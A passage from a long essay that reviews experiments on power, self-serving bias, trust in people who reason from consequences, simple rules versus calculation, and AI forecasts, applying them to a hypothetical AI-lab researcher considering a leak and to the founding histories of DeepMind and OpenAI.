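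### Power

Yudkowsky's argument is about power, whereas most of these experiments gave people a few dollars or a role in a game. A 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues came closer by making some of its 478 participants leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would earn. A leader could raise her own pay by choosing an option that reduced the total for the group. Leaders with more followers, or with more options to choose from, did this more often. In a second experiment, people who scored higher on a measure of honesty behaved better at first, but they too became more corrupt when given power.

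This supports the second half of Yudkowsky's story, in which power corrupts the person who has won it. It is weaker evidence for the first half, in which he sincerely believes that everyone will benefit. The leaders could see that they were taking money from the group, and nobody asked them, before they had power, to predict how well they would behave. An experiment could test the first half by asking people whether the group would gain from putting them in charge, and then putting some of them in charge. Without such results, the claim that the feeling of righteousness is unreliable rests mostly on history and on experiments about other temptations.

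Fraud has also damaged research on dishonesty. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people cheat less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. One of its three experiments used mileage reports from a car insurer's customers. In 2020 the original authors and others published new experiments in which the effect did not appear. In 2021 the journal retracted the paper, after a blog run by researchers who check data showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance figures.

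The bargaining results and those on wilful ignorance do not depend on that paper. But the affair is a warning to sophisticated consequentialists, who adopt habits because they work. For eight years, the evidence seemed to show that signing first made people more honest with almost no effort.

### Correcting the bias

The evidence suggests that knowing about a bias is not enough to remove it, so injunctions may still be needed. In some of his classes, Spamann showed a randomly chosen half of the students a message reminding them that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. It had no detectable effect on their predictions. When researchers told participants in the lawsuit experiments about the bias, the participants expected the other side to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. These results support Yudkowsky's doubt about redoing the calculation,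 at least for people who do no more than remind themselves to be fair.

A more demanding exercise, listing the weaknesses in one's own case, worked much better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the lawsuit experiment with 49 pairs of MBA students and asked half the pairs to do this before negotiating. In the other pairs, the plaintiff's guess at the judge's award was on average about $21,800 higher than the defendant's, when the real award was $30,560. Among the pairs that had listed weaknesses, the gap was about $4,700, and only 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

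The sample was small, and these percentages represent one pair out of 23 and nine out of 26. The instructions also told participants that awards often turn out worse than people on their side expect, so some may have lowered their guesses because of that hint rather than their lists. But psychologists have reduced other biases, such as overconfidence, by asking people to argue against their own conclusions.

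The result counts against the view that only a ban can protect people from their own self-serving judgement. A consequentialist who distrusts her judgement has at least three options: adopt an injunction, require an independent person to agree, or make herself write down the case against what she wants to do. An injunction protects her even when she is too excited to list the objections honestly. The other two let her break the rule in some of the cases where that really is best.

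The researcher could write two lists before she decides, one of the weaknesses in the case for leaking and one of the weaknesses in the case for silence. The first would include the possibility that a rival would learn more from the plans than any regulator would. The second would begin with her salary and her friends at the lab. Babcock and colleagues could compare their students' judgements with a judge's ruling, but she will have no such check. If both lists look equally persuasive, the experiments give her no way to tell which one her own interests biased.

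## Experiments on trust in people who reason from consequences

Even if the researcher corrects her own bias, her employer cannot see that she has and must guess whether she will keep its secrets. The worry that people place more trust in someone who hates lying than in someone who weighs the consequences of lying has so far rested on intuition. Psychologists have tested a version of it, mostly by telling participants how a stranger answered a moral dilemma and asking how much they would trust the stranger.

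### The footbridge and the trust game

The best-known of these experiments are in Everett, Pizarro and Crockett's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (2016). American participants read a version of the train puzzle that Yudkowsky discusses, in which the innocent person is a large stranger on a footbridge above a runaway trolley. They then saw two other people's answers. One person approved of pushing the stranger off because "it is better to save five lives rather than one", and the other disapproved because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences".

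In the first study, 195 participants rated the person who rejected the push as much more moral and trustworthy. The effect sizes (d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) were 1.1 for morality and 1.07 for trustworthiness. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

Participants risk nothing when they rate someone's trustworthiness, so the later studies added a trust game. An investor receives some money and may send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies what she sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. The investor gains only if the trustee returns more than she sent, so the amount she sends measures her trust. Participants always played the investor, and the trustee was someone whose answer they had read.

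Everett and colleagues also changed the dilemma. In the trapdoor version, a switch drops the stranger onto the track, so nobody has to shove him. In the switch version, the trolley is diverted onto a side track, where it kills one worker, but saving the five does not depend on his death. In the last version, a soldier caught in a trap begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death, and the commander could stab him first.

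| Dilemma | Participants | Share sent to someone who rejected the killing | Share sent to someone who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, hypothetical money | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Trapped soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

Participants distrusted people who would use a man's body as a tool, and the trapdoor result suggests that physical violence was not the only reason. The distrust disappeared when the death was a side effect, since the gap in the switch row could easily be chance. In the soldier's case, participants sent more money to the person who approved the killing, apparently because the soldier wanted to be killed.

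In a further study with 454 participants, the soldier said outright whether he wanted to die. Participants trusted people whose verdict matched his request. Among these people, trust did not detectably depend on whether they justified the verdict by consequences, by a ban on killing or by respect for the soldier's wishes.

The footbridge answers affected the amount of money sent less than they affected ratings of trustworthiness. In the largest study, with 740 participants, they shifted ratings by 0.89 standard deviations and the amount sent by 0.31. If the amounts followed a normal distribution, an investor whose partner rejected the push would send more than an investor whose partner approved it about 59% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

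Bostyn and Roets (2017) repeated the work in *Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas* and concluded that they had clearly confirmed the main finding. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the attempt as successful in its entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*.

### Trusting people who agree

About seven in ten participants rejected the push themselves, so they may simply have trusted people who agreed with them. Everett and colleagues did not think so, because participants who approved of the push showed no consistent preference for others who approved. But the researchers acknowledged that these participants might have had two preferences that cancelled out, one for people like themselves and one for people who refuse to kill.

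Six years later, Bostyn ran a larger experiment and reached a different answer from his replication. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, had 930 North Americans play nine trust games with 10 credits each. Participants knew nothing about their first partner. The other eight partners had each judged a story in which a military doctor can divert leaking gas from a room of patients into a room guarded by one soldier. The experimenters varied details of the story, such as the number of patients and whether the gas was lethal.

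Participants who would have diverted the gas sent about 2.7 more credits to a partner who agreed with them than to one who did not. Those who would have left it alone sent about 1.5 more to a partner who also refused. The number of patients had more influence than any other feature of the story, but changing it shifted these gaps by at most about half a credit. Since most participants favoured diverting the gas, people who reasoned from consequences received more trust overall.

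The experiment used only one story. The researchers also excluded 470 of their 1,400 participants, mostly for failing a comprehension question they later thought was confusing, but including everyone changed the results little. A pilot study with 272 people found the same preference for agreement in the footbridge dilemma. Using the soldier as a means made no detectable difference to trust, which seems to contradict the 2016 explanation. But in that version the doctor tricked the soldier into turning on the ventilation, which differs from using his body to block a trolley.

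*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) offers a way to separate the two effects. It reports four experiments with 2,604 participants in all. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom gave their own view of a dilemma and then read a recommendation from an adviser, described to some as a human expert and to others as an AI system.

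Whether participants agreed with the advice predicted their trust much better than whether the adviser endorsed or rejected killing one person to save others, with a test statistic eight or nine times as large. But when Myers and Everett held agreement constant, participants still trusted advisers who rejected the killing more, even in dilemmas like the switch case. So people mainly trust those who share their moral views, but they also distrust reasoning from consequences to a lesser degree.

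Participants also trusted the AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice. Among participants who agreed with their adviser's recommendation, those advised by an AI were less confident than those advised by a human that they would agree again on another problem. Across the four experiments, people expected AI to reason in a utilitarian way. These results may depend on the AI's manner and the stakes, however. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency when the stakes were high, particularly if it recommended accepting harm to one person to save more. When the stakes were low, they generally trusted a warm chatbot more.

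### Why a calculating partner is less reassuring

One explanation for the remaining distrust is that a partner who calculates may abandon you when the calculation changes. Suppose a partner's help is worth 3 to you each time. Nine times in ten, she loses 1 by helping. The tenth time, she would lose 20 by helping, and you lose 30 if she doesn't. If she always checks her loss first, she will help only when it is small, and relying on her is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 30 = −0.3, so you are better off without her. If she helps without checking, relying on her is worth 3. She then loses 2.9 on average (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20), so she still benefits overall if your trust is worth more than that to her.

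Everett and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak in which "cooperating without looking" at the costs can be a stable strategy for both sides. Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested the idea in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). In one of their games, people could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. When others could see how they decided, they were more likely to cooperate without finding out. Those who did so seemed more trustworthy and were in fact more trustworthy.

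People who reject killing in a dilemma may not deserve the extra trust they receive. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* reports that investors put more trust in people who rejected the killing, but that those people were no more trustworthy as trustees. Agreeing to help without first asking how much is required is better evidence of what a person will do than an answer to a trolley problem, because it can require a sacrifice and the answer requires none.

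Experiments that Myers and Everett review also support the idea that people value predictability. In one by Turpin and colleagues in 2021, participants thought people who made utilitarian choices were less moral and less predictable, and the difference disappeared when the researchers made them seem more predictable. The trapped soldier case complicates this, because participants sent less money to the person who refused to kill, even though someone who always refuses is perfectly predictable. They seem to have wanted a partner who would reliably respect other people's wishes, which is more specific than wanting one who follows rules.

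For people who work on AI risk, the expensive tenth occasion would be the decisive moment that many of them say they expect.

### Harming some people and caring about everyone

Consequentialists differ from most people in at least two ways. They may accept harm to one person for the sake of many, and they count a stranger's welfare as much as a friend's. Psychologists call the first instrumental harm and the second impartial beneficence. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) examined the two separately in four studies with 2,086 participants. Participants saw people who endorsed instrumental harm as less moral and trustworthy, and entrusted them with less money. The effect was weaker for people who endorsed impartial beneficence. Participants preferred a friend or spouse who gave special weight to those close to them, but had no such preference for a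 political leader.

*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto, Crockett and colleagues, 2021) tested trust in leaders using dilemmas that governments actually faced in the pandemic, in a survey of 23,929 people in 22 countries in late 2020. Three dilemmas involved instrumental harm, such as whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first. The other two involved impartial beneficence, such as whether a country should keep its own protective equipment or send it wherever people needed it most.

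Participants rated their trust in leaders who had taken one side or the other of a dilemma. Some also voted for a leader to control a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep part of the money. Endorsing instrumental harm lowered trust on both measures, while endorsing impartial beneficence raised it. The researchers suggest that leaders should think carefully before giving opinions on dilemmas that policy cannot resolve, because doing so may make people less willing to follow their advice on other matters.

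A person who reasons from consequences loses the most trust by being willing to harm people who have not agreed to it, especially if she would use them as a means. She loses little or none when the harm is a side effect or the victim has requested it. If she says that everyone's life counts equally, her friends may trust her less, though voters may trust her more. Saying that the choice was hard helps a little. In the 2016 studies, it made people who approved of the push seem less immoral, but it did not significantly increase the money that participants sent them.

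People also look for qualities other than trustworthiness. According to *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, people who reject harmful trade-offs come across as warm, and people who accept them come across as competent. Everett and colleagues noted in 2016 that we may want different things from a friend and from a lawyer. A regulator choosing someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe might prefer a person who is comfortable with trade-offs, provided that the regulator decides what to do with the estimate.

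### From trolleys to labs and regulators

The dilemmas in these studies were about killing or rationing, not about breaking a promise, leaking a document or exaggerating a danger, which people working on AI risk are more likely to face. Promise-breaking would probably matter more to an employer than a view about trolley problems, but this is a guess from the theory, not an experimental result.

It is also unclear how well hypothetical answers predict conduct. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared people's answers to imaginary dilemmas with their choices in a real one involving mice, and found no association. Bostyn and Roets (2019) confirmed this in a reply to critics, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, and calculated that the study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one they had found in a separate, hypothetical version.

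Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, answered that trolley dilemmas are interesting because of the contrast between cases, like the switch and the footbridge. That is a fair defence of using them to study moral judgement, but it doesn't help an employer who wants to know from one answer whether a person will keep a secret.

A lab that has worked with someone for years has much better evidence about her than one sentence about a stranger would provide. If she has kept awkward confidences before, her philosophy may hardly matter. But if she weighs the consequences each time, her record comes mostly from occasions when keeping her word took little sacrifice, and the lab might still worry about an occasion when it would take a lot. The public knows less about her than the lab does, so it is closer to the position of the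 participants in the pandemic study.

The preference for agreement is a particular danger for people who work on AI risk because they are a close-knit group. In Bostyn's experiment, people who accepted a trade-off sent more to others who accepted it. An advocate who tries out her reasoning on like-minded colleagues may therefore gain their trust and expect the same from a legislator or a journalist. She would learn more by trying it on someone who disagrees with her.

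Bostyn and colleagues think policymakers are fairly safe if they follow majority opinion, and may even gain support. That advice helps little with a step most people have never considered, and it would be bad advice if the majority were wrong about the danger. But an advocate can at least find out what people think before assuming they will trust her motives.

The results about consent apply more directly to the labs. If the public interprets a company's argument about less careful rivals as a decision to endanger people who never agreed to the risk, the experiments suggest that the company will lose trust even if its calculation is correct. The same company might not lose trust by saying that it wants the benefits of AI to reach every country.

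### Hiding the reasoning

An obvious response is to keep the calculations private and talk like someone who thinks lying is just wrong. People already do something like this. According to Myers and Everett, Rom and colleagues found that people reject harmful trade-offs to seem warmer and more moral.

The real-money footbridge study gives a rough idea of how much trust an advocate could gain by hiding her reasoning. Participants sent 59% of their money to someone who rejected the push and 40% to someone who approved it. Suppose people would trust her at 59% if she hid her reasoning and 40% if she was open, but would never trust her again if she was exposed. Over ten years, hiding would then give her more total trust if the chance of exposure was below about 7% a year.

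If her exposure also halved people's trust in two honest colleagues, the chance would have to be below about 4% a year. These figures assume that exposure destroys all trust in her, which is probably too pessimistic for a private opinion about trolleys and about right for breaking a promise she had called unbreakable. Everett and colleagues point out that a strict rule leaves less room for excuses, so a person who preaches one and breaks it is easier to condemn as a hypocrite.

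Keeping the secret for ten years would also be difficult. People in AI safety have long argued in public about expected value and extinction, and an employer can read what they wrote. The gain in trust also comes from the listener's mistake. Someone trusted at the 59 level because she hid her reasoning will get access she would not otherwise have had, and will be able to do more damage when she decides that the stakes are high enough.

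Turpin's result suggests that becoming predictable is a more honest option. Before she signs, the researcher could tell the lab which narrow exception to secrecy she would make, such as for imminent danger. The lab might trust her less than someone who promised absolute silence, and it might not hire her. But if it accepted her terms, she would have nothing to hide, and she could use the exception if she had to without overriding the lab's wishes.

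## Tests of simple rules against explicit calculation

People may trust a colleague more when she follows simple rules, but that does not show that she makes better decisions. Economists and psychologists have compared simple rules with calculation in fields where the right answer eventually becomes known, such as investment, diagnosis and bail. Simple rules often do as well as more elaborate methods that use more information, and sometimes better.

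### Why ignoring information can help

Suppose commutes in a town average 30 minutes, and each person's usual commute differs from this with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Traffic and weather make single trips vary by a further 15 minutes. Somebody wants to estimate Ana's usual commute from timings of three of her trips.

If he guesses 30 minutes, as he would for anybody in town, his average squared error is 25 (5²). If he averages Ana's three trips, he will be right on average, but because the sample is small, his average squared error is 75 (15² ÷ 3). He would need more than nine trips for Ana's own record to give a better estimate.

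Statisticians call these two sources of error bias and variance. Bias is the error a method would make even with unlimited data, and variance is the error that comes from relying on one particular sample. Expected squared error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance, and any noise that no method could predict. A flexible model can fit almost any pattern, so it has little bias, but when data are scarce it also fits patterns that arose by chance.

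An ideal calculator would combine both sources, giving Ana's trips a quarter of the weight and the town's average the rest, which cuts the error to about 19. But to find those weights she has to know how much people differ and how much trips vary. If she mistakenly gave the trips three quarters of the weight, her error would be about 44, worse than with the crude rule. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty about people who discount their own judgement.

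### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

In a well-known theory of investing, investors estimate each asset's average return and how the assets move together, then calculate the mix that gives the most return for its risk. A much cruder method is to put the same amount into each asset. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 versions of the theory on seven sets of market data and found that none was consistently better than equal shares.

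Their earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how much the optimisers lost through poor estimates. It measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation. For a group of American stock-market sectors, the best possible mix, chosen with hindsight, had a monthly ratio of 0.38. The standard method, which used only past data, had a ratio of 0.08, and equal shares had 0.19.

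The draft also explains the failure with an example of two identical assets, which each return 8% a year and nearly always move together. If an investor mistakenly estimates the first one's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of her money into it, funded by a 535% bet against the other. With 25 assets, she would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before the standard method could be expected to beat splitting her money equally. Investors typically use five or ten years.

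This does not prove that equal shares are best. DeMiguel and colleagues say they used the rule as a benchmark, not as a recommendation. They expect optimisers to do better when there are few assets, plenty of data and a large gap between the best mix and the equal one.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the tests with data up to 2023. Again, no method beat equal shares in every dataset, though more methods than before did so in at least one. The standard method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for equal shares in one dataset, but 0.06 against 0.22 in another, so an investor would have had to know beforehand which kind of market she was in to choose the better one.

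The choice of dataset can also make a method appear to win. Li examined 13 methods that their inventors claimed beat equal shares. All 13 did so on one popular dataset, but a comparison across many datasets gave the opposite result.

Splitting money equally among assets works well partly because of what the assets have in common. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) proves that the rule becomes optimal as the number of assets grows, provided that a single factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks cancel out. Being simple and needing no data is not enough, since the same is true of putting everything into the alphabetically first asset, which nobody would expect to do well.

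### Formulas against expert judgement

Psychologists have compared formulas with experts since the 1950s. In a typical study, a clinician and a formula both predict something about the same people, such as a diagnosis. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the studies on human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33 to 47% of studies and the expert in 6 to 16%. In the rest they did about equally well. The results were similar whether or not the experts were experienced, and experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person.

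The formulas can be very crude. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies in which researchers put several measurements on a common scale and added them up with equal weight. The table shows the correlation between three kinds of prediction and the actual outcomes, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| What they predicted | Data | Expert judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to data |
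|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades in Illinois | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' ratings of students in Oregon | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The "judges" of the Illinois grades were other graduate students, and the Oregon figure for judges rests on only 23 cases. Still, equal weights beat the judges every time. They also beat the fitted weights in the two small samples and lost to them in the large one, as the trade-off between bias and variance predicts. Dawes says that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per measurement to beat equal ones.

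Dawes explains the results by saying that experts are good at choosing which information to look at but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored various features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' own scores did.

Dawes's evidence counts against weighing many considerations in one's head and trusting the overall impression. It does not favour rule-followers over everyone who calculates, because adding up scores is itself explicit calculation. The portfolio tests count against fitting an elaborate model to little data. A researcher who guesses three probabilities and multiplies them has the advantage of having written her reasoning down, but she has no data behind the guesses.

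### Overriding a formula for a special case

Formulas don't cover every case. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, a sensible person ignores the formula. For anyone who follows rules, the question is how often the exceptions people think they see are as well justified as this one.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, and the judges could overrule it. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, the researchers could estimate how much misconduct, such as missing court or being rearrested, would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did.

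When judges overruled the algorithm, the rate of misconduct by defendants rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and they paid more attention to relevant facts that it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or drug use. The weaker judges were more likely to overreact to vivid events, and they detained more low-risk people after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

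The skilled judges had about as much experience as the others, so a judge could not have told from her years on the bench whether she was skilled. The court could find out by comparing thousands of decisions with their results. If it knew only the averages, it would do best to forbid overrides, but once it knew which judges were skilled, it would do better to let only them overrule the algorithm.

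Hiring shows a similar pattern. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. As evidence pointing the other way, they cite the finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

A person may also override a formula because she wants something other than what it measures. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges departed from a risk score at sentencing in systematic ways that suggested they cared about more than the risk of another crime, so the departures need not have been mistakes. The researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment from adopting the score.

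These studies give the best available measure of how often people are right when they feel sure that a case is special, which Yudkowsky could only assume. But a bail judge sees exceptions every day, whereas an employee may consider leaking once in her life. She could be among the skilled 10%, but neither she nor her employer has any results that would show whether she is.

### How good forecasts about AI have been

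Calculating the consequences of an action related to AI usually requires a forecast of how AI will develop. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

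In the institute's original report on the tournament, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A consequentialist who took the experts' figure would value the same safety measure about eight times as highly as one who took the superforecasters'. The two groups were equally accurate on short-term questions, so their accuracy there gives a consequentialist no reason to prefer either figure.

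The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that both groups also underestimated AI progress on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. It says recent results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. The forecasters disagree widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to solve at least 60% of a set of hard programming problems by 2030, but the median forecast is much lower.

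The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which both groups expected AI to have a larger effect than they had nine months earlier. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The definition is demanding and requires AI to outperform leading professionals in nearly all desk work.

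Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, have moved much further. According to Benjamin Todd's review *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), its users' average estimate of the time left before general AI fell from 50 years to five in four years. In July 2026 the site's date for the first general AI system was October 2032, somewhat later than in Todd's review. Large revisions are reasonable when the news is surprising, but anyone who had planned around the first estimate would have had to abandon the plan.

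The researcher's choice can depend on which forecast she uses. In the earlier example of repeated dealings, a leak worth 80,000 lives was better than silence unless she could expect more than 16 years of trusted work. If her influence ends when general AI arrives, she has about six years according to Metaculus and should leak, but 24 according to the median expert in the institute's survey and should keep quiet. The two sources define general AI differently, which explains part of the gap, but neither definition establishes when her own work will stop mattering. With the lower estimate of 16,000 lives, silence is better if she can expect more than 3.2 years of trusted work, and both forecasts exceed that.

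An AI system can do better on tests without being harder to control, so the record of underestimates does not show that AI is more dangerous than forecasters think. It is also easier to predict a test score two years ahead than the chance that one leak prevents a catastrophe, because forecasters can practise predicting scores and find out whether they were right, which they can't do for the leak.

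### Acting without knowing the long-run effects

Some philosophers see a more basic problem than poor forecasts. James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her looks like the right act, but one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Almost anything people do may change who is later born, so the effects they can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman concludes that consequentialism cannot give people much guidance.

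A common reply is that unknown effects cancel out. If a bandit has no more reason to expect a tyrant from sparing the woman than from killing her, he can ignore both possibilities and go by what he knows. Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for some cases in *Cluelessness* (2016), but she thinks it fails when a person has definite reasons to expect large effects in both directions and cannot say which reasons are stronger. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is aid that saves children's lives but also changes the size of the population, which has further effects that may be good or bad.

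Leaks from AI labs fit her description well, since there are reasons to expect both benefit and harm. Suppose the researcher cannot defend any single probability that her leak would help, only a range of 40% to 70%. The expected result then ranges from a loss of 16,000 lives to a gain of 32,000.

Two reasonable principles for such cases lead to opposite choices, and she can't settle which to adopt by doing more arithmetic. The first is to choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. On that principle she should stay silent, because silence neither gains nor loses anything in her calculation. The second is to minimise the most she could regret. Leaking could lose 16,000 lives that silence would have saved, while silence could forgo 32,000 lives that leaking would have saved, so on this principle she should leak.

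The long-run effects of a world where lab employees keep secrets are as hard to foresee as those of one leak, so rule consequentialism faces the same problem. A rule consequentialist who thinks she knows the best code has reached that answer only because she stopped considering long-run effects.

In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen apply the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure to people with limited knowledge and time. They argue that a simple procedure that ignores most long-run effects can be the rational way to decide, depending on the problem.

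### Options that do acceptably in many scenarios

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed tools for making policy decisions under deep uncertainty, where nobody can defend precise probabilities. Analysts test policies against a wide range of possible futures and look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them, instead of one that is best on a single forecast. An invented example, with scores out of 10, shows how this can change the choice of an AI policy.

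| Policy | AI is easy to control | Hard to control, careful rivals | Hard to control, reckless rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay ahead of rivals | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Never build it | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Build slowly, with outside inspectors | 6 | 6 | 5 |

If the three futures are equally likely, staying ahead has the highest average, at 6.7. If a score of 5 or more is acceptable, only building slowly is acceptable in every future.

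Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two difficulties with this approach in *Tough Enough?* (2022). Advice to do well in "most" scenarios may implicitly treat the scenarios as equally likely, although deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out assigning probabilities to them. It is also unclear why anyone should settle for an acceptable option when she could look for the best one and count robustness as an advantage.

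The result also depends on the analyst's choices. If the minimum acceptable score were 7, no policy in the table would pass in every future. Adding a future in which dangerous AI arrives before any inspectors are ready might also rule out the slow policy. Still, the method shows which assumptions matter, and people who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can sometimes agree on a policy that is acceptable under both views.

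### Which simple rule

The simple methods won in fields with many similar cases and known results. Investors have decades of monthly prices, and courts learn which defendants fail to appear. Decisions about advanced AI are few, and nobody will learn in time whether most of them were right.

Simple rules normally work better than elaborate models when data are scarce, but that doesn't show which simple rule a lab should follow. "Stay ahead" and "never build it" are equally simple and need equally few estimates, yet they require opposite actions. A lab that adopted a wrong rule would make a mistake every time it applied it.

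Dawes says equal weights do well only when people already know which measurements matter and whether a higher value on each is good or bad. Admissions officers, for example, already knew that better grades are a good sign. In AI strategy, people disagree about the direction, for instance whether another careful lab lowers or raises the risk, and a crude formula that gets the direction wrong is worse than no formula.

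The tests support everyday moral rules, such as a lab employee's rule against breaking her word, more than they support any slogan about who should build AI. People have kept and broken promises for thousands of years and have seen what usually followed, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt, at least for ordinary promises. The support is weaker in a case as unusual as the researcher's.

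Dawes suggests that clinicians who distrust formulas write down predictions about their patients and check them later. The researcher could still test her own judgement this way on smaller questions, such as which of the lab's plans will go ahead or how governments will respond when somebody else discloses a danger. After a few years, she could see from the record whether she tends to be right when she feels sure, though it would not settle whether she should leak.

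## Decisions made for safety that may have sped up AI

Dawes's advice to record predictions and check them later also works on other people's past decisions. Since 2010, people who thought AI might be catastrophic have founded three of the leading labs and developed one of the techniques behind modern chatbots, giving safety as a reason each time. Critics think this mainly brought dangerous AI closer.

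The dispute is mostly about indirect effects. The founders knew what they and their staff intended to do, but the critics complain about the investors and rivals who followed them. A consequentialist who is sophisticated in the indirect-effects sense would have tried to account for what those investors and rivals did too.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. The following year, Legg said he considered AI the greatest risk of the century and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. People who worried about AI helped the company get started. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, who made the first major investment, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later took a stake of about 1%. If general AI was coming, they had reason to want its development led by people who took the danger seriously.

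Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so the lab came to depend on one of the richest companies in the world. Google would probably have become a leader in AI without DeepMind, because it already had its own deep-learning group, and that side of the company published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. DeepMind's founding probably did more to make general AI a respectable corporate goal than to change which techniques people discovered.

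It also alarmed the people who founded the next lab. In a May 2015 email that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December they and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit, saying that it could focus on benefiting humanity because it had no need to make money.

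The emails also show how quickly the plan changed. In early 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer, and Musk agreed. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more money than donors would give, and they argued about who would control a for-profit company. Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent an AI dictatorship, but that his terms would let him become a dictator if he chose. Musk left in 2018, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

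Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, which a court can decide without settling whether AI would have arrived later if nobody had founded OpenAI. On the second question, the journalist Karen Hao concluded in her history of the company that no other firm or investor put comparable sums into scaling up language models until after ChatGPT. After OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, Google's head of AI research urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google held back until ChatGPT alarmed it two years later.

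If Hao is right, OpenAI's founders were wrong about how soon Google would race ahead, and their own success then led Google to do so. But it is hard to say how long Google would have waited otherwise. Computing power was getting cheaper, and Google, which already had the transformer, might have scaled it up a few years later even without OpenAI.

### Human feedback, from a backflip to ChatGPT

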